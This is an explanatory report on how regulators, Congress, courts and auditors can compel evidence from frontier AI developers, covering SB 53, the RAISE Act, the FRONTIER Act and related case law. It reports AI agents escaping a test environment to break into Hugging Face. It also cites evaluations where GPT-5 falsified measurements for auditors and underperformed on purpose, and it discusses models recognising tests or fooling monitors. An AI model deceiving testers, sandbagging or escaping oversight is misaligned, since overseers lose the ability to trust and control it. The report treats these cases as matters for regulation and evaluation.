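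Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model and its weights from theft, and the results of adversarial testing. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule under which companies would report every quarter on activities planned for the next six months.

The duty applied to training rather than release, so it covered models that a developer meant to keep for itself. But it rested on an executive order, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalised its rule. Critics had also doubted whether a statute about defence supplies could support continuous reporting by commercial software companies, and no court settled the point. A later president could issue a similar order as long as Congress keeps renewing the 1950 Act.

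The threshold of 10^26 operations outlasted the order. State legislators adopted it, and the FRONTIER Act, the main federal bill on the subject, also uses it.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires three kinds of disclosure. A developer must publish a report when it releases a model. It must also report any critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement agency, within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The state receives the incident reports and risk summaries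 in confidence.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has much the same triggers but a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Reports go to an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which has long supervised banks and insurers and demanded records from them. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compared the two laws as they stood in January 2026 and found a further weakness in both. The state receives a summary of the risks but not the test results behind it, and neither law provides for an independent check of the summary.

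Illinois addressed the last of these points. Its legislature passed SB 315 in 2026, and IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from an association of privacy professionals, identifies independent audits as the bill's main difference from the other two laws. Audits happen on a schedule, so they do not depend on an incident occurring or on the developer noticing it. The evidence also goes first to an outsider with time to examine it, which an emergency management office may not have.

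### Why the Hugging Face attack fell outside SB 53

In July 2026, half a year after California's SB 53 took effect, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, note that the attack did not trigger mandatory reporting because the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly.

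The definition has four parts. One covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury, and another covers loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. A third covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The attack on Hugging Face caused no known injuries and far less than a billion dollars of damage.

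The remaining part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It comes closest to what happened, but it excludes behaviour in an evaluation "designed to elicit" that behaviour. California's attorney general could argue that the exclusion does not apply because a test of hacking skill is designed to elicit hacking, not deception of the company running the test. The state would still have to prove that the agents deceived OpenAI rather than merely escaping its supervision, and that the deception raised catastrophic risk.

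The injury requirement is understandable, since legislators wrote the law before any such attack and the requirement spares the state from reading about every minor malfunction. But a regulator may learn more about future risk from an agent that breaks out of a test and causes little damage than from an accident with casualties, because the same failure could recur with a more capable model. The only outside investigation of the attack was one that OpenAI agreed to. According to Goyal and colleagues, it lasted six days, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report.

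### Knowing whom to ask

Even a broad power to demand evidence is of little use to a regulator who does not know there is anything to ask about. Kwon and Casper describe this as a circular problem, "where oversight requires information that only oversight could compel". Outsiders learn about a released model without the developer's help, because customers complain about it, researchers test it and competitors study it. They cannot do this with a model that only the developer's staff can use, so the regulator has no reason to send a demand about it, and without a demand will probably never hear of it.

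Kwon and Casper find the problem in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that developers using more than a set amount of computing power would have to submit their models to a Department of Energy testing programme. Officials could ask for code, training data and even weights. But Kwon and Casper observe that officials would first need to know which companies to investigate, and that the bill's enforcement provisions would apply only once a company released a system.

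The incidents of 2026 weaken the argument a little, because several of the models involved were internal and outsiders still found traces of some of them, for example on the German wiki. But a regulator who relied on such traces would learn only about models that had already misbehaved outside the company, and might miss some of those, as Services Australia missed the intrusion into its own systems. Regulators of other dangerous industries do not rely on accidents to discover problems. Kwon and Casper point to American nuclear plants, where federal inspectors work on site, and to drug companies, which must submit their trial plans before they begin testing.

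New York requires large developers to register with the state, so its officials at least know which companies to question. California has no such requirement and must work out for itself which companies its law covers. That is not difficult while only a handful of well-known companies train frontier models, but it will become harder if training gets cheaper. Kwon and Casper caution that registration identifies developers and not their internal systems. The quarterly summaries may not fill that gap, because in both states some of the terms that bring internal use within the law, such as "extensively", are undefined, which leaves developers to interpret them.

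An employee can also solve this problem by reporting a model that the company has not mentioned. California's law is stronger here because it protects certain employees who do so, while Kwon and Casper found no such protection in New York's. Neither state had combined registration with whistleblower protection, though the two would work well together, since officials could learn from registration which company to ask and from a whistleblower what to ask for.

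### Letters and subpoenas from Congress

Congress can also compel evidence on any subject it could legislate on, but most letters its members send to companies are only requests. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists many examples. In late November 2026, 27 House Democrats wrote to 12 technology companies with questions about their contracts with the Department of Homeland Security. The Democrats were in the minority, so they could not force the companies to reply.

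A congressional subpoena comes from a committee, and the majority party controls the committees. Many House committees let the chair issue one alone, while Senate committees more often require a vote or the minority's agreement. If the recipient refuses, the full chamber can hold it in contempt and refer the matter to the Justice Department for prosecution, or either chamber can go to court to enforce the subpoena. But the Justice Department answers to the president, who may not want the company prosecuted, and a lawsuit can outlast the two-year term of the House that brought it. Most recipients negotiate, and they often hand over less than the subpoena originally demanded.

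The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections and will take over the committees when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and that their oversight plans include how AI companies disclose safety incidents. Ed Markey, a Democratic senator, suggested that there would be a great many subpoenas. A company that ignored or half-answered a letter about its agents in 2026 may therefore receive the same questions again, with a penalty for not answering fully.

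Unlike the other American powers, a congressional subpoena lets a committee publish what it obtains if its members vote to do so, which developers are likely to find uncomfortable. The FTC, by contrast, must generally protect the trade secrets it receives. Committee members also decide what to ask for, often with a small staff and limited technical help. In November, House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which intends to establish the causes of AI incidents quickly and inform Congress. A caucus, unlike a committee, cannot issue subpoenas, so it will rely on its members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence services.

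### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would replace much of this patchwork. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in the House with four other members on 23 July 2026, according to the announcement from Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026). The House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). In September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package could be ready for a floor vote in December.

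The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers, each with all the duties of the tier below:

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Public report on each new model it releases; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion over 36 months | Registration; published safety framework; yearly audit; regular summaries of risk from internal use |
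| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion over 36 months | Continuous assessment by a licensed verifier |

A company must meet both the revenue and the spending test to move up a tier. One that spent billions on models for its own use and sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier and would not have to register, however capable those models were. The bill therefore leaves part of the circular problem unsolved.

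Incident reports would go to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The bill's definition of a critical safety incident closely follows California's, but omits the words about death and injury from the parts on stolen weights and loss of control. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have counted as a loss of control under this definition, although the bill does not define "loss of control".

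The yearly audit tests whether a large developer has followed its own safety framework. The auditor must have access to all the records, systems and staff "reasonably necessary" for the task, but the developer can forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require the work to be done on its premises. The developer then publishes the report with redactions, and must send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it redacts.

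Because a company can comply fully with a weak framework, the bill adds independent verification organisations for the very large developers, which the Under Secretary would license. These verifiers would judge whether the framework and the safeguards are adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier must report at least every six months to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot ask for changes before officials see the report. The verifier must also mention in the report if the developer withheld anything important. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an incident, and can see the supporting material on request. A developer that refuses a verifier access faces a penalty of up to a million dollars a day.

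Article 91 gives the European Commission a general power to demand documents from a developer, but the bill gives the Under Secretary no such power. Officials would mostly see evidence that an auditor or verifier had decided to collect. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* defends this use of outside specialists because it draws on their expertise "instead of baking detailed technical standards into law". This argument has some merit, because any list of tests that Congress wrote in 2026 would soon be out of date. But each developer would hire its own verifier from a small market with very few customers, and a verifier that asked for too much might lose one. The bill would have to counteract that pressure through its rules on conflicts of interest and the Under Secretary's duty to revoke the licences of verifiers that fail in defined ways.

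The states would lose the most. Section 9 would bar them from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of the laws the clause targets. A state could argue that obligations already in force are not "new", but that reading would defeat the clause's purpose. In return, state attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and could sue developers over violations, but states could no longer define the evidence that developers must disclose.

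The elections have changed the bill's prospects. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting it and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not yet accepted the changes. The new version would override state laws only where they are less strict than the federal one, so Illinois could probably keep its audits, and California could ask for more than Congress does. It would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Much of that work happens inside companies, on unreleased models, so the new duties would cover some of the activity that regulators find hardest to see. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses and must be reintroduced.

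## How courts limit a demand for evidence

A regulator usually drafts the demand for evidence, and if the company objects, a judge decides how much of it the company must obey. Most disputes end earlier, in a private agreement on a narrower demand, but both sides bargain based on what they expect a judge would do. The leading cases concern newspapers, salt and cement, so applying them to AI developers takes some guesswork.

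### The American test

In *Oklahoma Press v. Walling* (1946), newspaper publishers refused to give their records to federal labour officials, arguing that the officials first had to show that the law on wages and hours covered the publishers. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the officials wanted the records partly to find out whether it did. The Court also held that the officials did not need probable cause, the evidence of wrongdoing that police need for a search warrant. By the same reasoning, an agency could demand a developer's computing records to learn whether its models cross a legal threshold.

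In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the FTC had ordered salt producers to report how they were complying with a decree against price-fixing. The Supreme Court held that an agency can investigate "merely on suspicion that the law is being violated", or simply to assure itself that nobody is violating it. A demand is valid if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is "not too indefinite" and the evidence is "reasonably relevant".

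A demand is definite enough if the company can tell which evidence it has to produce. Judges measure relevance against the subject of the investigation, which the agency defines. The FTC's 2023 AI resolution covers almost any product that uses AI, so most of a developer's records are relevant to something the agency could investigate under it. The agency therefore largely sets the standard by which a court judges its demand.

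A company can still object that a relevant demand is too burdensome. In *FTC v. Texaco* (1977), the federal appeals court in Washington required a company making this objection to show that compliance would "unduly disrupt or seriously hinder" its normal business. Large companies can seldom show this. OpenAI could point to what it was spending to search its own logs, but the FTC would answer that the company had paid for the search and stayed in business.

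Judges defer less to an agency when they suspect it has an improper motive. In August 2025 a federal judge blocked an FTC demand to Media Matters, a group that monitors conservative media, after finding that the demand was probably retaliation for the group's reporting on the social network X. The FTC appealed. An AI developer that had publicly criticised the government could make the same argument, but it would need evidence of the agency's motive.

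### The right to see a judge first

Los Angeles once required hotels to show police their guest registers on request, and made it a crime to refuse. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck the rule down because hoteliers could not have a neutral decision-maker review the request before facing a penalty. The review can be brief, and the police can guard the register in the meantime if they suspect that someone will alter it.

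The FTC's demands easily meet this requirement, since only a court can enforce them. The judgment matters more for new laws. A statute that fined a developer for each day it kept an inspector out, without letting it go to a judge first, would be open to the same challenge. Closely regulated industries are an exception, but in *Patel* the Court counted only four: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and running car scrapyards. AI development would fit poorly on that list, at least until governments have regulated it for much longer.

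The Supreme Court's judgment in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) affects the first part of the test, the agency's authority. Judges previously had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but now they decide for themselves what the statute means. When an agency demands evidence, however, courts usually ask only whether it plainly lacks authority, and they leave harder questions about the statute until the agency brings a case. A developer might therefore have to hand over a model's records even if it could later persuade a court that the FTC Act, a consumer protection law of 1914, does not cover a model that no customer ever used.

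*Loper Bright* is a greater threat to standing duties based on an old statute. If a future president revived the reporting duty under the Defense Production Act, a court would not have to defer to the Commerce Department's view that the Act authorizes it.

### Necessity and reasons in European law

The closest European precedents come from competition law, where the Commission has long had the power to request information. The regulation governing those requests uses much the same words as Article 91, including "necessary", so the EU courts will probably draw on these precedents.

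In *SEP* (1994), the Court of Justice held that information is necessary if the Commission could reasonably suppose that it would help determine whether the suspected infringement had taken place. This is not much stricter than the American test of relevance. The larger difference is that the Commission must already suspect a particular infringement. It may not go on a "fishing expedition", demanding evidence in the hope of finding something to suspect, whereas *Morton Salt* permits an American agency to do almost exactly that.

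The Commission must also explain why it needs the information. *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (C-247/14 P, 2016) concerned a questionnaire to cement manufacturers that covered transactions in 12 member states over ten years. The Commission described its suspicions only in general phrases, such as restrictions on trade and "related anticompetitive practices". The Court of Justice annulled the request because this description was too vague for the company or a court to tell whether the Commission needed the information. In the Court's view, the Commission should have been able to say what it suspected by then, because it had inspected the companies' offices more than two years earlier and had already sent them several requests.

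In 2020 the European Commission ordered Meta to produce internal documents that contained certain search terms. Meta complained that ordinary phrases such as "big question" and "not good for us" would capture large amounts of irrelevant material. In *Meta Platforms Ireland v Commission* (T-451/20, 2023), the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, rejected the challenge. It expected Meta to show why each search term was too broad. Meta did win protection for documents containing sensitive personal data, such as employees' medical details. Its lawyers could examine these documents with officials in a virtual data room before any of them went into the Commission's file. Meta appealed to the Court of Justice, whose rulings on points of law are final.

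An AI developer cannot simply reuse these arguments against a request under Article 91. In competition law, the Commission requests information to investigate a suspected infringement, but it can use Article 91 to assess whether a provider is complying even when it does not suspect a breach. The ban on fishing expeditions will therefore protect developers less than it protects companies in competition cases. The duty to give reasons will probably protect them nearly as well, because it comes from the EU treaties and applies to every binding act. A developer therefore has some right to reasons under Article 91 even if a court decides that the stricter "exact grounds" wording in Article 94 does not apply.

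The more the Commission already knows, the more fully it must explain a request for information. Its first requests about security, in August 2026, could reasonably be general because it was only starting to supervise AI developers. By November it had their answers and incident reports. If it now sent OpenAI a very broad request and explained it only with a sentence about checking compliance, the company could argue, as HeidelbergCement did, that the Commission knew enough to be more specific.

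### Whether a developer can sue over the request itself

In competition law, a company can go to court to challenge a request that the Commission makes by decision, and the decision must state this right. The company can't challenge a simple request, but it may ignore one. Requests under Article 91 are all binding, but the Act mentions court review only for fines.

A developer could probably challenge a request directly, although the Commission could argue from the above that it has to refuse, wait for the fine and challenge that. Under the EU treaties, an act can be challenged if it has binding legal effects, whatever its name. In *Deutsche Post* (2011), the Court of Justice allowed a direct challenge to an order for information that the Commission had sent to Germany in a state subsidy case, although Germany faced no fine for disobeying it. The case for a direct challenge is stronger for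 a request under Article 91, because a developer that waited for a penalty would be risking a very large fine on its lawyers' view of the word "necessary".

The deadline for suing is only two months and ten days. A company that clearly could have sued in that time but did not is usually barred from raising the same objection later. It is not yet certain whether this rule would apply to Article 91, so a careful lawyer would file within the deadline.

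A developer that challenges a request in court must still answer it while the case continues, unless it separately obtains interim relief. For that, it would have to show that answering would cause it serious and irreparable harm, which is difficult when officials have a duty of confidentiality. HeidelbergCement received its questionnaire in 2011 and won its case in 2016, after the Commission had dropped the whole investigation. A late victory still has some value, since the Commission cannot rely on evidence it obtained unlawfully. In practice, though, the Commission decides the scope of the request during the period when the evidence is most useful.

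In the United States, delay favours the company because a developer can withhold the disputed evidence until a judge rules on the FTC's demand. An American regulator therefore has good reason to accept less evidence than the law entitles it to, if it can get that evidence sooner.

### Self-incrimination and legal advice

A company in the United States cannot withhold evidence on the ground that it would incriminate the company. The Supreme Court held in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that the Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination belongs to people, not corporations. An executive whom the FTC orders to testify can refuse to answer a question if the answer might expose him personally to prosecution, but he cannot use the privilege to withhold the company's logs.

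European law gives companies slightly more protection. Under *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the Commission can make a company supply facts and existing documents, however damaging, but cannot make it admit the infringement that the Commission has to prove. It could therefore ask a developer when its agents first left the test environment, who was told and what the company did next, but not ask it to confirm that its safeguards breached Article 55. This protection helps little when the facts alone establish the infringement. For example, if a provider has to report serious incidents without undue delay, the Commission could make it disclose the date on which its security team understood what had happened, because that date is a fact, even though disclosing it is close to an admission.

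Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers. In the United States it covers in-house lawyers as well as outside firms, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), but it protects only what people told the lawyer, not the underlying facts. In EU competition cases it covers only communications with independent lawyers qualified to practise in Europe, and the Court of Justice refused in *Akzo Nobel* (2010) to extend it to in-house lawyers.

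If a developer's general counsel in San Francisco wrote a memo on why nobody noticed an escaped agent for eight weeks, the FTC probably could not obtain it, but the European Commission could if it applied the competition rules strictly. This difference gives developers a reason to have outside lawyers commission the review of any serious incident, though that does not always protect the review from disclosure. In 2020, a US federal court ordered Capital One, an American bank, to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach. The bank's lawyers had commissioned the report, but the bank would have wanted much the same one for business reasons anyway. Developers investigate escaped agents to fix the problem, so courts may treat many of their incident reports the same way.

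### An example: a year of agent transcripts

A hypothetical developer tested its agents' hacking skills two million times in 2026, and each attempt produced a transcript. Its monitoring software flagged 3,000 attempts in which an agent contacted a computer outside the test. A regulator demands all the transcripts from that year's cyber evaluations, but the developer offers only the 3,000 flagged ones.

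If the regulator is the FTC, it will say it is investigating whether the company deceived customers by advertising secure testing. A judge would probably find the inquiry within the agency's authority, since the company did make claims to customers. The demand is huge but definite. The developer's best argument is that the other 1,997,000 transcripts show agents doing ordinary exercises and have nothing to do with security. The FTC would reply that only the company's own software classified them that way, and that it may have missed some escapes, which is probably enough to make the transcripts reasonably relevant.

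The remaining issue is the burden on the company. Copying two million files costs a frontier developer very little. Checking them for privileged material, personal data and customers' secrets costs far more, and a judge might respond by letting the company deliver them in stages, beginning with the flagged attempts. The judge might also exclude tests that the company ran for a client after promising to keep details of the client's systems secret, or at least require special handling for them. But most of the demand would stand. If the FTC received fewer transcripts, it would probably be because its lawyers had agreed to a sample before anyone went to court.

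Before an EU court, the parties would first dispute whether the transcripts are among the documents that Article 55 requires a provider to draw up, because the Commission does not have to show that it needs those documents. The developer would argue that the Act requires only a report on the tests, not every line the agents produced. The developer's reading is more natural, since otherwise the necessity requirement would hardly ever apply to test data.

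The transcripts would then count as additional information, and the result would depend on the reasons the Commission gave. If it wrote only that it wished to assess compliance with Article 55, the court would probably uphold the request for the flagged attempts, which plainly bear on whether the safeguards worked, and annul the rest because the Commission had not explained why officials needed every transcript. If it wrote instead that the developer had left a known escape out of an earlier answer, so that officials could no longer rely on the developer's flags, all two million transcripts might be necessary. The developer could still argue that a random sample would reveal a faulty monitor just as well.

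An EU court that accepted this argument could annul the request, or a separable part of it, but could not rewrite it to ask for a sample instead, so the Commission would have to start again. The Commission would therefore do well to ask for the flagged attempts, a sample and the remaining transcripts in separate questions, so that it does not lose all three if one goes too far. An American district judge has more freedom to adjust the terms on which the company complies.

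Neither court would ask whether transcripts were the right evidence. The transcripts might be nearly useless without the test network's settings, which show what the agent could reach and what was supposed to stop it, but no judge would add those settings to the demand if the regulator forgot to ask for them.

### When publication becomes a taking

American constitutional law is a much greater obstacle when the state wants to publish the evidence than when a regulator keeps it confidential. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without "just compensation", and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the U.S. Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets.

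Monsanto, a pesticide maker, had to give the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) its test data before it could sell a product. Whether disclosing the data was a taking of Monsanto's property depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted it. Before 1972 the statute did not address secrecy, so Monsanto had no firm expectation of it and disclosure was not a taking. From 1972 to 1978 the statute protected trade secrets, so disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking. After 1978 the statute expressly allowed the agency to publish safety data, and Monsanto knew this when it applied, so disclosure was not a taking.

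Publication threatens a trade secret more than disclosure to regulators does, because the secret exists only as long as it is kept. A developer that shows its training methods to officials with a duty of confidentiality still has the secret and can still use it against competitors. If the officials publish the methods, the developer loses that property. Justice O'Connor, the only justice who wrote separately in *Monsanto*, distinguished publication from internal use more sharply than her colleagues did. She would have treated publication of even the pre-1972 data as a taking, and would have sent the question of the agency's internal use back to a lower court.

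Keeping filings confidential does not fully protect a regulator from a takings claim, however. Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that part of the complaint in *Monsanto* was that the agency used one company's data to approve its competitors' products. An AI regulator that learned of an effective safeguard from one developer and then required that developer's rivals to adopt it might face a similar claim, even if it published nothing.

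An American court has struck down a whole statute for taking trade secrets only once. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court in Boston held unconstitutional a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand and allowed the state to publish them. Musser points out that the two judges in the majority disagreed about why. One thought that publishing a secret destroys the property altogether, which is a taking in itself. The other applied the more flexible test from *Penn Central* (1978), which weighs the economic damage, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. Developers can cite the result, but they cannot rely on either judge's reasoning as the view of the court.

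### Drug prices and the state of the law in California

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, has since been more favourable to disclosure. An Oregon law requires drug manufacturers to report to the state when the price of an expensive drug rises by 10 percent or more in a year. The state publishes the reports but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires their release. Manufacturers had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets by the end of 2023, according to their trade association, PhRMA, and Oregon had not published any of them. The association sued anyway, arguing that every use of the public-interest exception would be a taking of property.

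In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), Koh and Bea disagreed about free speech but agreed that the takings claim failed. Koh, writing for the majority, compared the manufacturers to Monsanto after 1978, because they had chosen to sell drugs in Oregon knowing that the state might publish the information. The majority also noted that releasing part of a secret may leave most of its value intact. But it decided only that publication would not always be a taking, so a company could still sue over a particular secret once Oregon released it.

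The Ninth Circuit relied on more than a century of drug regulation to show that manufacturers should expect disclosure rules. AI has no comparable history, so a developer would say that its industry is different. But that history may not be necessary for secrets that a company develops now, because since 2025 any developer can see that states want to know about its training data and tests. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) argues for this reason that legislators should settle the rules early, before developers have built their businesses on an expectation of secrecy.

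Developers will file evidence more willingly if legislators promise to keep it secret, but under these cases the state may have to pay compensation if it later publishes the evidence, as in *Monsanto*'s middle period. Reserving the right to publish reduces that risk but gives developers a reason to write less down. As a partial remedy, Musser suggests letting developers claim compensation through arbitration. The Supreme Court accepted such a scheme in *Monsanto*, and the lack of one contributed to the result in *Philip Morris*. Some scholars doubt that a state can make a company give up its property as a condition of a licence, so a statutory warning about publication may not spare the state from paying compensation.

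California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act avoid most of the problem by letting developers withhold trade secrets from what they publish. But Oregon's experience suggests that if companies decide what counts as a secret, they will claim thousands of them, and a small agency is unlikely to contest many.

The EU has no takings clause of this kind, but the Commission must protect companies' business secrets. Under *AKZO Chemie* (1986), the Commission must notify a company before disclosing material the company says is secret, and give it time to go to court. A developer in Europe can therefore try to stop publication in advance, whereas an American company with a takings claim may only be able to seek compensation afterwards.

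### Compelled speech and xAI's lawsuit

The First Amendment also protects a right not to speak, and companies have used it to challenge disclosure laws. How strictly a court examines such a law depends on what the law requires the company to say. For plain, uncontroversial facts about a product, the state need only show that the disclosure is justified and not unduly burdensome. For other commercial speech, it must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. For speech about politics or other contested matters, the law must be closely fitted to a compelling interest, and few laws meet that test.

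The Ninth Circuit upheld Oregon's reporting rule under the middle test. It considered the rule well fitted partly because the state publishes the information, which leaves manufacturers free to tell their own customers whatever they like. Bea disagreed with Koh and would have applied the strictest test to the requirement that manufacturers explain why they raised a price, because it makes them justify themselves on a controversial subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the same court had blocked a California law that required social networks to report how they define hate speech and extremism. Under these cases, a state can more safely ask a developer how many times its agents escaped than ask it to explain how dangerous it thinks AI is.

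xAI has raised both objections, takings and speech, against AB 2013, a California law that took effect on 1 January 2026. The law compels publication, not filing with a regulator. Anyone who offers generative AI to Californians must post a "high-level summary" of the data used to develop it, on 12 subjects that include the sources or owners of the datasets, their size, when the developer collected them, and whether they contain personal information or copyrighted works. It has no exemption for trade secrets and covers systems released since 2022. A company that released a model in 2022 cannot now choose to stay out of the market to protect its secrets, which, as Hattingh observes, weakens California's argument that disclosure is simply a condition of doing business there.

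xAI sued in December 2025. It says that its choice of datasets is a trade secret and that publishing even a summary would help competitors. This is not absurd. Musser notes that copyright and patents protect little of what goes into a model, so developers depend on secrecy more than most industries, and that a description of how a company collects data could help someone plant harmful material where the company will find it. But the law asks only for general descriptions. A company can say that it filters its data without revealing how, and OpenAI and Anthropic had already published summaries.

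On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's description of its own datasets "generalized" and "abstract", according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*. The company had described how AI developers in general compete but had not shown what was distinctive about its own data. A developer therefore has to tell a court a good deal about a secret to show that it has one, though courts can let it do so under seal.

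Bernal was less certain about the speech claim, according to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help customers compare products. Applying intermediate scrutiny, he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, but a preliminary injunction requires that success be likely. More evidence might show that the summaries are of little use to consumers or that the state asked for too much. He also rejected the claim that the law was too vague, since its list of 12 subjects tells developers fairly well what to write.

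xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. The judges seemed sceptical of the company's arguments and cited the court's recent rulings on drug prices and climate disclosures, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported. But Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, notes that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. The district court has paused its own proceedings in the meantime, the law remains in force, and xAI has posted a summary. Even a victory for California would decide only that the law can operate while the lawsuit continues.

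The Supreme Court may change the rules before then. PhRMA has asked it to review the Oregon judgment, in a petition now called *PhRMA v. O'Day*. According to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O'Day*, one question is whether companies in "highly regulated" industries can have any reasonable expectation that their trade secrets will stay secret. PhRMA's *Reply Brief for the Petitioner* (2026) says that governments already rely on the judgment to justify disclosure in "emerging industries". *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law* (Moreno, 2026) reports that on 22 June the justices asked for the federal government's opinion on whether to take the case. If they take it and rule for PhRMA, xAI's takings claim would become considerably stronger, and so would any developer's objection to a law that makes its filings public.

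## How technical advisers and auditors determine what evidence is needed

Judges do not correct a regulator that asks for the wrong evidence, so people who know how developers build and test models have to work out which records the regulator needs to answer its question. Some advise governments, at Britain's AISI or on the EU's scientific panel. Others work for a handful of non-profits and companies that examine models by agreement with the developers.

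### From a legal duty to specific questions

Statutes describe evidence in general terms. California's SB 53 requires regular summaries of the risk from internal use but does not specify what they should contain. The EU's code of practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, asks for a description of how the developer uses a model but gives no further detail. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes more specific questions, such as how long models work without a person steering them (seconds, minutes, hours or days), what share of the changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether the developer has tried to make a model fool its own monitors. Officials can compare companies' answers to such questions more easily than general assurances that the risks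 are low.

Expertise also helps with definitions. Most writers apply the term internal deployment only to unreleased models, but Charnock and colleagues count any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as writing training code or generating training data, even if customers can use it too. A demand drafted with the usual definition would not cover a released model used to help build its successor.

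They accept that full answers could reveal a company's research strategy, so they would send the sensitive details to regulators and trusted outsiders and give the public summaries. They admit this doesn't help a developer whose real worry is that the regulator will dislike what it reads.

### Evidence that a model deceives its testers

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to test their most capable models. A model that recognises a test could behave well only during the test, so a regulator might reasonably ask whether the results can be trusted, but that question is too broad to put in a demand for evidence.

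For an assessment at OpenAI in November 2026, Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, set out four claims to check, each of which needs different evidence. The claims, which the blogger thezvi reprints in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are that training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developer's intentions, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that the models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

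Black-box access is enough for many deception tests. The assessor invents a situation in which lying would benefit the model and observes what it does. Apollo Research's *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* describes 2025 tests in which GPT-5 sometimes sent auditors falsified measurements to avoid a regulatory violation, and sometimes underperformed on purpose so that nobody would remove its capabilities. Such results prove that a model can deceive, but a clean result is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the assessor may have tried the wrong situations or the model may have recognized them as tests. Assessors can also decline to give an opinion. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that Apollo did so for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

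Assessors benefit from seeing the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working on a problem. Developers often hide the raw version from customers, so an assessor has to ask for it. METR (2026) received it for an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, along with a "railfree" version of the model (apparently one without its usual safeguards), a technical guide and written answers to a questionnaire. This is much more than a customer gets, but all the model access came through an API, which doesn't allow an assessor to inspect the network itself.

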